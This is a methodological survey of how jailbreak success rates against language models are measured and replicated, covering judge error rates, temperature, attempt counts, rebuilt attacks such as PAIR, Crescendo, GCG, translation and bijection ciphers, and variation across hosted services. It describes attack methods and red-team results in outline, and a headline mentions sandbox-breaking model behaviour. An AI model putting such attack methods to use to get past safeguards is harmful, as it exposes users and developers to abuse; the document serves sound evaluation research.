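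Evaluators who correct a judge's scores for its error rates need fewer labels if they measure those rates on one model and reuse them for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make a comparison between models worse than no correction. On biology questions from a general knowledge test, the difference between one judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this difference, so a small mismatch in error rates becomes a large error in the corrected score. In one comparison, the correction with shared error rates ranked the weaker model higher, with high apparent confidence.

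### False positives over many attempts

False successes accumulate over repeated attempts just as real ones do. If every response fails and the judge wrongly passes each with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 1%, 63% of requests have at least one false success after 100 attempts. At the leaderboard judge's 2.3%, the share would be 90%. To keep the share below 5%, f would have to be about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 unsuccessful responses.

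The independence assumption matters a lot. If the judge has a 10% error rate on a tenth of the requests and never errs on the rest, the average is still 1%, but at most 10% of requests can ever show a false success. Judges probably fall between this case and full independence, since they make more errors on some topics and response styles than on others.

Missed successes, by contrast, matter less as the number of attempts grows. If a request succeeds on 5% of attempts and the judge catches 76.4% of the successes, the chance that it catches at least one in 100 attempts is 98%, compared with 99.4% for a perfect judge. For ASR@100, a judge that misses many successes may therefore cause little error, but a judge that is good enough for one-shot ASR can be far too lenient.

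### Temperature and wording

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites retest studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Verdicts can vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time.

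Temperature 0 does not guarantee stable verdicts from a judge either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four commercial models at temperature 0 as judges of ordinary answers, ten times each. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Gemini's changes mostly canceled out, and the same models stayed at the top of its ranking in every run.

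Random judging errors can cancel out in the overall rate, but they still affect a paired comparison, which relies on individual verdicts. If 5% of verdicts flip at random between two runs on 100 requests, the runs will disagree on about five requests even when the attack hasn't changed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a similar problem with the judge's instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize accuracy barely moved the overall score, but the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than with a plain rerun.

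For safety verdicts, the wording of the judge's instructions can also change the overall rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of a judge's prompt on responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points across the six models, and still averaged 10.8 points among prompts that differed only in phrasing. Both averages are larger than most of the measured effects of inference engines and GPUs.

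### Requiring every verdict to agree

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter scoring rule for when verdicts vary. A jailbreak counts as a success only if the judge returns a harmful verdict all k times. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which searches a tree of rewritten prompts) and Crescendo (which builds up over several turns of conversation) against five open models. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

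Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. At judge temperature 0, the ASR was the same for every k. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was Crescendo's, from 86% to 32% at k = 10.

The introduction to *The Great Pretender* describes these 54 points differently, as a higher judge temperature inflating the ASR from a single verdict. The definition supports the fall reported in the results. If one verdict on a response is harmful with probability v, then

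chance of k harmful verdicts out of k = v^k

At temperature 0, v is 0 or 1, so k makes no difference. A higher temperature moves v away from 0 and 1. A response whose v drops from 1 to 0.91 passes all ten verdicts only 39% of the time, while one whose v rises from 0 to 0.09 almost never does. Under this rule, small drops in v for harmful responses therefore lower the ASR a lot, while similarly small rises for other responses barely increase it. If v fell to 0.91 for every response that passed at temperature 0, that would account for nearly all of Crescendo's fall, but the ASR from a single verdict would drop only from 86% to 78%. With one verdict, a higher temperature can raise or lower the ASR.

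#### Reliability or a stricter standard

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict from the judge overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points. Their experiments can't establish this, because they have no human labels to show which responses were really harmful, and a lower rate isn't necessarily more accurate.

Suppose half the responses are harmful, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, with independent errors on each verdict. A single verdict per response then gives an ASR of 50% on average, which is correct. Requiring all ten of ten verdicts to be "harmful" removes nearly all the false positives but also 65% of the real successes, so the ASR falls to 17%. A majority vote over nine verdicts would handle random errors better, classifying 99.9% of both harmful and harmless responses correctly. Neither rule helps when the judge makes the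 same mistake about a response every time.

In these experiments, the verdicts on each jailbreak prompt apparently all concerned one saved response. The target model's standard temperature was 0.5, so new responses should have varied, yet the ASR did not depend on k when the judge's temperature was 0. The fall in ASR from k = 1 to k = 10 therefore measures how consistent the judge is, and a larger k sets a stricter standard for success. The rule could measure how reliably a jailbreak prompt works if each verdict concerned a new response to that prompt.

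Their procedure for creating attacks comes closer to measuring reliability. It keeps a jailbreak prompt only if the judge flags k responses in a row, each generated with a different seed. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the final ASR by 12 to 30 points under the ten-verdict rule. This result would matter to an attacker who needs a prompt to work every time, but the increase reflects a longer search as well as better prompts.

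### Eight attacks under three judging procedures

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways:

- A phrase search counts a response as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase.
- A classifier from Huang's team, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gives each response a risk score, and scores above 0.5 count.
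- Qwen3 30B follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to avoid counting empty jailbreaks. It rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. The answer counts if it is not a refusal and the two ratings add up to at least 7.

The table combines the three target models, so each rate comes from 150 cases.

| Attack | Phrase search | Classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
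|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

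The classifier gave translation a much higher success rate than Qwen3 did but found no successes for the science-fiction story, so it is not just a stricter version of the other judges. The phrase search can also miss successes. On Vicuna, it counted persuasion as successful on 46 of the 50 requests, while Qwen3 counted all 50.

Qwen3's ranking seems the most plausible of the three, but nobody had checked this judge against human labels. Qwen3 also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was partly scoring attacks it had helped produce. It ranked persuasion first but PAIR only sixth, which doesn't suggest a simple preference for those attacks. The number of responses per attack also varied, from one for the story to as many as 25 for rewriting, so the table does not compare the attacks at equal effort.

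#### A hundred responses without an attack

When Llama 2 answered each unmodified request 100 times, the ASR was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3.

A false-positive rate of 0.7% per response would produce the 50% success rate even with no real successes. But the 42% from the informal manual reading suggests that most of the successes Qwen3 reported were real. If 42% is right and Qwen3 missed no real successes, its false-positive rate was about 0.15% per response, which would still have added about four of the 50 requests to the success count. The manual reading followed no written criteria, so the 42% and the estimates based on it are rough.

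#### A changed number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking without changing the judge, by changing the number of attempts each attack was allowed. On Vicuna, rewriting led the science-fiction story by 64% to 32% when rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the story had a single response per request. When rewriting had one search of up to five rounds and the story had five responses, the story led by 66% to 16%.

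Chance can't explain a gap of 50 points on 50 requests. The number of responses is one cause, and another is that rewriting lost four of its five starting points, which gave it fewer different prompts to explore. The story's ASR rose as expected from repeated attempts on requests that differ in difficulty. If all 50 requests had been equally hard, five attempts would have raised it from 32% to about 85%.

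### Two judges on 5.27 million responses

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, HarmBench's Llama 2 13B classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned Gemma 2B, on the same 5,269,564 responses. The responses came from ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests. An attack succeeded on a request if the judge counted any of the resulting responses as a jailbreak.

StrongREJECT's judge gave consistently lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The size of the gap depended on the attack and the model, with differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. It varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Switching judges could therefore change how defenses rank against each other, even if the responses stay the same.

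Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for this comparison, but they argue that where the two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong. This is true only if both are meant to apply the same definition. HarmBench counts a clear but incompetent attempt to help as a success, while StrongREJECT requires a specific and convincing answer, so the judges can disagree about a willing but useless response and both be right. The five million responses give a very precise estimate of the size of the disagreement, but not of how much of it is error.

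### What human checking can repair

A statistically significant difference between two models can disappear when humans label the responses instead of an automatic judge. Beyer and colleagues re-examined Guan and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. With an automatic judge, the ASRs were about 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude, a highly significant difference (p = 0.004). With human assessment they were 8% and 10%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The judge had overstated the ASR of both models, but Claude's by more than twice as much as o1's.

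For attacks with many attempts, human reviewers mainly need to check the responses that the judge flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, from five attacks on four models. Reviewers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

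This result shows that the other judges are poor at catching the first judge's false positives, so a second automatic judge is a weak substitute for a person. Agreement among several judges did not guarantee a correct label either, since for some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The result does not mean that judges are close to guessing in general, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had rejected, including the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

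A panel of judges can still remove mistakes that its members don't share. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) requires four of five judges from different companies to confirm each success. An earlier panel of three in the study worked badly because one member confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also corrects ASRs by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that were harmful. In one case this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction suits requests with a single flagged response, but it lowers the ASR too much when requests have several. If each flagged response has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one in ten is harmful. Reading several flagged responses per request gives a better estimate than multiplying.

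Reading only the flagged responses doesn't show how many successes the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 responses, and people read all 200 plus a random 300 of the others. If they find no successes among the 300, the judge could still have missed successes in as many as 1% of the unflagged responses, or 98.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defense. That is enough to reveal a badly mistaken judge, like the one that passed translated requests, but not to validate a judge for ASR@100. Even if a judge produced no false positives on 100 unsuccessful responses, its false-positive rate could still be 3%, and at that rate 95% of requests would show a false success after 100 attempts.

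Human labelers also disagree, and they need a definition of success before they start. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a judge's agreement with human labels rather than its correctness, because the labels may contain errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the labels they had bought and agreed with 95% of them. Written criteria and a second reader can reduce such errors, but researchers still have to decide whether a willing but useless answer should count as a success.

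Checking saved responses also can't show what an attack would have generated if it had continued. Many attacks stop at the first response the judge flags. If that response turns out to be harmless, the evaluator has to resume the search to find out whether the next attempt would have succeeded.

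## Replications of published attacks and what papers disclose

A rerun of a published jailbreak usually differs from the original in more than one way. The judge, the engine and the number of attempts may all be different, and the paper may leave out details of the attack. A gap between the original and rerun success rates can therefore have several causes at once.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

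*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan line by line. The agents could read the original code for 22 attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

Fang and colleagues then ran each attack with the settings from its paper, matching the benchmark, target model, attack parameters and, where feasible, the judge. If a paper covered several models, they used the most recent GPT model in its main results. In three cases, they used GPT-4o instead of human judges.

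The rebuilt attacks had an ASR 0.26 percentage points higher than the original papers reported, on average. The individual gaps ran from −16 to +20 points, with an average size of 5.7 points regardless of direction. Fourteen attacks did better than reported, fourteen did worse and two matched exactly. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating them leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the average size to 5.9.)

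The mean is close to zero because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. It shows that the rebuilt attacks were not consistently weaker or stronger than the originals, but not that any single result was close. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than 10:

| Attack | Reported ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
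| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The two SATA attacks come from the same paper, so their gaps may share a cause. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap partly to more reliable retries in their version. If they are right, the rebuilt attack is stronger than the original, and its higher ASR is a departure from the paper rather than a successful replication.

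Chance could produce gaps of this size. The results table gives no request counts or confidence intervals, but many of the rates for the rebuilt attacks are multiples of 2%, as tests of 50 requests would produce. If each run had independently drawn 50 requests and the true ASR was 80%, the average gap would be 6.4 points, and about six of 30 gaps would exceed 10 points. Runs that share the same requests should agree more closely, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the gaps.

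The gaps also vary with the published rate. For the 15 attacks with a reported ASR of at least 90%, the rebuilt ASR was 3.2 points lower on average, while for the other 15 it was 3.7 points higher. Very high rates have little room to rise, and they tend to fall when an attack is repeated, as selected results usually do.

### Repairing only the low results

If a rebuilt attack's success rate was more than 10 points below the one in its paper, another AI agent looked for the cause and revised the code. This was done for six attacks, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Attacks that exceeded their papers' rates by more than 10 points were not checked in this way.

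An improvement of 8.6 points on six of 30 attacks raises the overall mean by 1.7 points, so without the repairs it would have been about −1.5. (The final gaps listed for these six attacks average −5.7, which would make the effect about 2.1 points.)

Some of the repairs probably fixed real mistakes. But this procedure would raise the mean gap even if there were nothing to fix, because it kept a revised attack only if its ASR was at least as high as before. Suppose all 30 attacks were perfect copies and the gaps were noise with a standard deviation of 8 points. About three attacks would fall more than 10 points short. Rerunning only those three and keeping the higher result would raise the mean gap from zero to about +1.5. Investigating large gaps in both directions would avoid this.

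The near-zero mean is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The average gap of nearly 6 points better indicates what a careful replicator should expect for a single attack.

### Working without the original code

Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks built with and without the original code. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers reported an average of 77.0%. Using the code raised ASR by 48.6 points for GTA, a complex attack that runs over several turns, and by about 5 points for EquaCode, which mostly fills in a template.

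These five attacks are not a typical sample, since Fang and colleagues chose some of them because they exceeded their published rates by the most. Across all 30 attacks, those built from the paper alone were on average 4.5 points below their published rates, and those built with code were 2.0 points above. This difference is in the same direction as in the five attacks but much smaller, and some of it may come from the judges, because all three attacks with human judges were among those built from the paper alone.

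In slides for a conference talk, Fang and colleagues list the details that the code usually settled: default values, prompt formatting, retries and the scaffolding around the attack. Papers often mention these details only briefly, although they affect how many attempts an attack gets and what text reaches the target model.

A replication's result also depends on who reads the paper. When Fang and colleagues used a different AI model for planning, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46% and ReNeLLM's from 72% to 54%, while a simpler attack's ASR rose by 3 points. A person could misread a complicated paper in the same way. A replication may therefore fail only because the paper's description was incomplete or the replicator misunderstood it.

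Correct code doesn't guarantee a matching rate either. Fang and colleagues compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand, and all four passed, including ReNeLLM, which had a gap of +13.5 points. For ISA, the repair step showed that the main logic already matched the original, but its ASR stayed 16 points too low. The researchers suspect message formatting, the default limit on response length and the provider's behavior.

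### Retests that changed the judge or the model

#### Translation into Scots Gaelic

Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and they printed the beginning of one successful answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, later sent the request behind it again at temperature 0 and collected three full answers. All three began much like the published one, but none contained useful information.

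This retest covers only one example, so it can't show whether 43% was the right rate. GPT-4 again answered instead of refusing, but the standard for success had changed from any answer to a useful one. That change can determine the measured result, as it did for the translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Souly and colleagues also tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests and three models. Most of the jailbreaks scored well below the rates in their original papers. The comparison is loose because the models, requests and scoring all differed, and the judge Souly and colleagues used gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of judge could explain much of the difference. When they compared several judges with human ratings, a phrase search scored responses 0.48 too high on average, while a judge using their own written instructions scored them only 0.01 too high.

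The jailbreaks themselves may have caused many of the weak answers. Souly and colleagues sent the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. An attack can therefore overcome a model's refusal and still get little useful help from it.

#### A multi-turn attack on ten other models

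Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, reran TEMPEST, an attack that explores several conversations with the target model in parallel and drops the least promising ones. The original paper reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Young tested ten other models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the abstract are these 100 requests counted once for each model. The ASR was 96% to 100% on six models and 42% to 78% on the other four.

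Young concludes that the attack is still effective. That is fair for the six models, but the study can't confirm the original rates because it includes none of the original target models. Young also replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek V3.1 as the model that writes the attacks, allowed six parallel conversations instead of five, and reached the target models through Ollama's cloud service. If the ASR had been 60% on all ten models, nobody could have told which of these changes was responsible. Including Llama 3.1 70B, which has public weights, would have provided a direct comparison.

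DeepSeek V3.1 also judged the responses. Young compared it with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, on 500 conversations, and the two agreed on 78.8%. DeepSeek counted 74 successes that Llama Guard rejected, and rejected 32 that Llama Guard counted. A judge that counts too many successes makes an attack look stronger than it is, though Young argues that DeepSeek's tendency to count more successes strengthens the findings.

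The error could be largest for the most resistant models, because the attack repeats until the judge labels a response a success. GPT-OSS 20B produced an average of 80 responses per request, so the judge had many chances to label a failure a success.

#### Small samples and large effects

A small replication can also come close to the full result. *IndicJR* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for South Asian languages, compared a reduced "lite" sample with the full evaluation and found little difference in success rates, with correlations above 0.80 for each language. Several of the models had success rates of 97% to 100%, which almost any subset would reproduce.

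Cost often doesn't explain a small sample. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Search-based attacks can cost much more. Young's study took 14 days, about 97,500 model queries and roughly $2,400.

### Reporting only the best configuration

Because papers tend to quote the attack setting that worked best, Maple and colleagues propose two numbers to accompany the best ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

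VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Maple and colleagues calculated two measures for PAIR and for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a substitute alphabet through examples and then sends the request in that alphabet. The first measure is 0 if every configuration works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests that succeed under at least one configuration.

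| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

If a paper reported the 81% for Mistral without its settings, a replicator who picked one of the 36 configurations at random would get about 16% on average, a gap of 65 points even though neither side had made an error.

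The VSM depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. Six of the nine PAIR configurations allow only one or two rounds of revision, which naturally work less well than three. Counting only the three-round runs on Mistral gives a mean of 59% and lowers the VSM from 0.43 to 0.14.

In the bijection test on Mistral, the six configurations with the highest ASRs leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they don't encode the request. Among the 30 configurations that do change letters, the best ASR is 28% and the mean is 6%. The 81% is therefore not evidence that the substitute alphabet works. Readers can see this in the full table of configurations but not in the VSM, so the table is the most useful part of what Maple and colleagues ask authors to publish.

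Union coverage rises with the number of configurations for the same reason ASR@N rises with the number of attempts. To show that variety itself helps, researchers would have to run the best configuration as many times as there are configurations and compare the result with the union coverage.

### How much papers disclose

A replicator can only match settings that the original paper reports. Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 papers from five major machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 9,018 whose researchers had run open text models themselves.

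Of these papers, 2,257 had no link to code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the inference engine. The other 6,761 linked to code or a project page, 6,098 of them directly to GitHub. Pape and colleagues found a list of required software or a similar description of the environment in 3,860 of the GitHub repositories. That is 63% of them, or 68% after excluding 460 that were deleted, empty or contained only documentation.

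By these counts, at least 54% of the 9,018 papers had a software list or named their engine in the text. The true share is probably higher, because some papers with incomplete repositories may also name the engine in the text. Even a software list may not fix the versions, and it usually omits the temperature and the repetition penalty. The survey covers machine learning research in general, so jailbreak papers could disclose more or less.

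Security research has similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. These pitfalls include not identifying the exact model version and letting a prompt exceed the context window. A paper was counted even if it had only one minor lapse, so the result doesn't mean that all 72 reached wrong conclusions. But the review also found that seemingly minor pitfalls can distort results.

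Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna with a context window of 2,048 tokens. One of their attacks places twenty examples of compliance before the request, so the whole prompt would fit only if the examples averaged less than about 100 tokens each. If they were longer, the models received only part of the attack, which might help explain why it never succeeded on Llama 2. However, it succeeded on 44% of requests on Vicuna with the same window. Readers can raise this question only because the paper reports both the window size and the number of examples.

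The same paper describes one attack's settings partly as the defaults of a code repository, which can change. It also says that some details of how the researchers selected responses for judging are unspecified.

### Tracing a gap from 80% to 40%

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 80% on 100 requests. A replicator tries the attack on 20 requests from the same benchmark, and it succeeds on 8, or 40%. The best approach is to start with causes that can produce large gaps and are easy to check, and to change one thing at a time.

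The first thing to check is the number of attempts. The original team may have counted a success if any of ten attempts worked, while the replicator made one attempt per request. If the per-request success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.6 and β = 0.9, the one-shot ASR is 40% and ASR@10 is 80%, so the difference in attempts would explain the entire gap. The replicator can test this by running the same 20 requests with the original numbers of attempts, rounds and separate searches. If the original team saved every attempt, it can calculate its own one-shot ASR without running anything.

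Checking the judge usually takes no new responses from the target model. The replicator rescores the 20 saved responses with the original judge, using the same instructions as well as the same model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judging methods that used the same model and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. If the original judge counts 16 successes instead of 8, the replicator can read the eight disputed responses to see which judge is closer to the intended definition. An attack that stops at the first response its judge flags has to be run again with the original judge.

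The replicator should next check the chat template and the engine's default settings. Printing the exact tokens that reach the model will show whether the system prompt is missing or there is an extra start token. One run should use the original template and system prompt to test the input, and another should use the original length limit, context window and penalties to test the defaults. In the GCG experiments by Beyer and colleagues, leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR by 30 points, so a mistake in the input could explain most of the gap. An unusually low score on an ordinary mathematics test is another sign of a faulty setup.

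To isolate the effect of decoding, the replicator keeps the corrected template and defaults but switches to the original temperature and truncation. Sampling twenty responses per request at each decoding setting will show whether the average success rate really changes.

A replicator who used a quantized model to save memory can check whether precision affected the result by sending the same saved attack texts to the 16-bit version. If the attack tailors its text to the model, the replicator also needs to repeat the search on both versions. In experiments by Kharinaev and colleagues, quantization reduced safe answers to plain requests by at most about 15 points, so it is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap by itself. If a gap remains, the replicator can test the effect of smaller rounding differences by running the same requests in the original engine, and then on the original type of GPU.

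The remaining explanation is chance. If both teams drew their requests at random and independently, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 59 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap but could account for more than half of it. Running the corrected setup on all 100 original requests would resolve most of this uncertainty. The original verdicts on the replicator's 20 requests would help even sooner. If the original attack succeeded on only 10 of those 20, the sample was unusually hard and the replication had only two fewer successes than the original on the same requests.

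Each of these tests is weak with 20 requests and one response per request. McNemar's test can reach significance only if at least six verdicts change in the same direction, a shift of 30 points. Detecting a smaller shift requires more requests or several responses to each. The causes can also interact, so when one change closes the gap, the replicator should undo it and check that the gap returns.

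### The minimum a paper should report

Most of these checks are quick if the original paper contains the right information. Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers who run models themselves report the engine, model, precision, hardware, decoding settings and template, along with a score for each test item. A jailbreak study also has to describe its attempts, its judge and the configurations it tried.

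Harmful responses may be unsafe to publish, but the verdicts are not. Young, for example, released the outcome and query counts for all 1,000 tests while withholding the harmful conversations. At a minimum, a paper should give:

- the exact model version, the source of the weights and their numerical precision
- the inference engine and its version, the type of GPU and the batch size
- the system prompt and chat template, including any start tokens the engine adds
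- the temperature, truncation, penalties, response limit and context window as numbers, even if they are defaults
- the requests tested, how many there were and how the researchers chose them
- the number of attempts, rounds and separate searches per request, with the same number for the unmodified requests
- the definition of success, the judge's model, instructions and settings, and its error rates against human labels
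- every attack configuration tried, with the ASR of each
- the one-shot ASR and ASR@N, each with a confidence interval
- the verdict on every attempt at every request

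## Measurements on hosted and deployed systems

Someone who tests a hosted model can't report many of the details that can affect the result, because the model runs on a company's servers and the tester only sends text and reads the reply. The tester chooses the prompt, the number of attempts and the judge, and can often set the temperature and the length limit. The company chooses the hardware, the batching, the numerical precision, the version of the weights and any filters on requests and responses, and it can change any of these without renaming the model.

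### Different routes to the same model

Some services disclose part of how they process a request. According to *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026), OpenAI's responses include the service tier that processed the request, and Amazon Bedrock's prompt router returns the name of the model it picked. Users of the global endpoint on Google's Vertex AI can't control which region processes a request. Knowing the tier or region doesn't tell a user the numerical precision or batch size.

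OpenRouter forwards each request to one of several independent companies that host the model. By default, it favors companies with low prices and no recent outages. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) estimates that routing about 1.5 million requests for Qwen3 32B cost 37.8% less than paying the official price. The study measured cost and speed, and its researchers caution that their estimate doesn't prove the providers' answers are equally good.

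Providers can also have different limits on response length. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, the researcher requested up to 32,000 tokens per answer, but some providers allowed fewer, so the researcher had to exclude at least one provider for 12 models. If a jailbreak study uses the default routing, some attempts could have a shorter limit than others, even though the paper lists a single value.

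Two studies compared the text that different routes produce, but neither tested safety. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) audited 31 endpoints at which nine providers offered four Llama models. The researchers compared each endpoint's responses with responses from Meta's published weights, using a measure of this form:

distance² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

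A and B are the two sets of responses, and the similarity between two texts depends on how many positions match. The distance is zero if both sets come from the same distribution. Some endpoints were further from the published weights than a different language model would have been. The audit dates from summer 2024, so its results for individual companies are out of date.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) ran seven models through two routes each, keeping the model version and request settings constant. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output changed on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's API, but on only 2 through Amazon Bedrock. Its label changed on 4 prompts through the API and on none through Bedrock, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.125). The other models' labels did not differ detectably between routes either. Haiku was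 the only model running at temperature 0 without reasoning, and random variation may have hidden small differences in the others.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can also change within one service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

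The third fault came from a fast, approximate version of top-k, which sometimes dropped the most probable token. The fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic had found in December 2024 that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0.

Anthropic reported no measurements of refusals or jailbreaks, so these faults are evidence that behavior changed in general, but not that ASR changed. Its evaluations also failed to capture the degradation users were reporting.

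A jailbreak test would be unlikely to detect a fault of this kind. Suppose a fault raised the ASR by 20 points on the requests it affected. The measured ASR would rise by an average of 0.16 points if the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and by 3.2 points if it affected 16%. Both increases are well within chance variation for 100 requests. With sticky routing, however, all the requests in a tester's run might go to the faulty servers. The measured ASR would then be the full 20 points higher in that run, but the increase would disappear in the next.

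Changing a default can have a large effect even when nothing is broken. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several developers, had labeled some runs on Claude models "without thinking", meaning without reasoning before the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that these runs had in fact used reasoning, because the API had started turning it on whenever a request didn't specify the setting.

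In the corrected results of a test of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of 2,800 attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without. The successes came from only one of 14 scenarios with reasoning and four without, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Filters and substitute models

The same weights can also have different filters around them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards block a request to Fable, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 blocked about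 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A test of "Fable" therefore measures a mixture of models, and the mixture can change with each release:

measured rate = share answered by the substitute × its rate + share answered directly × the main model's rate

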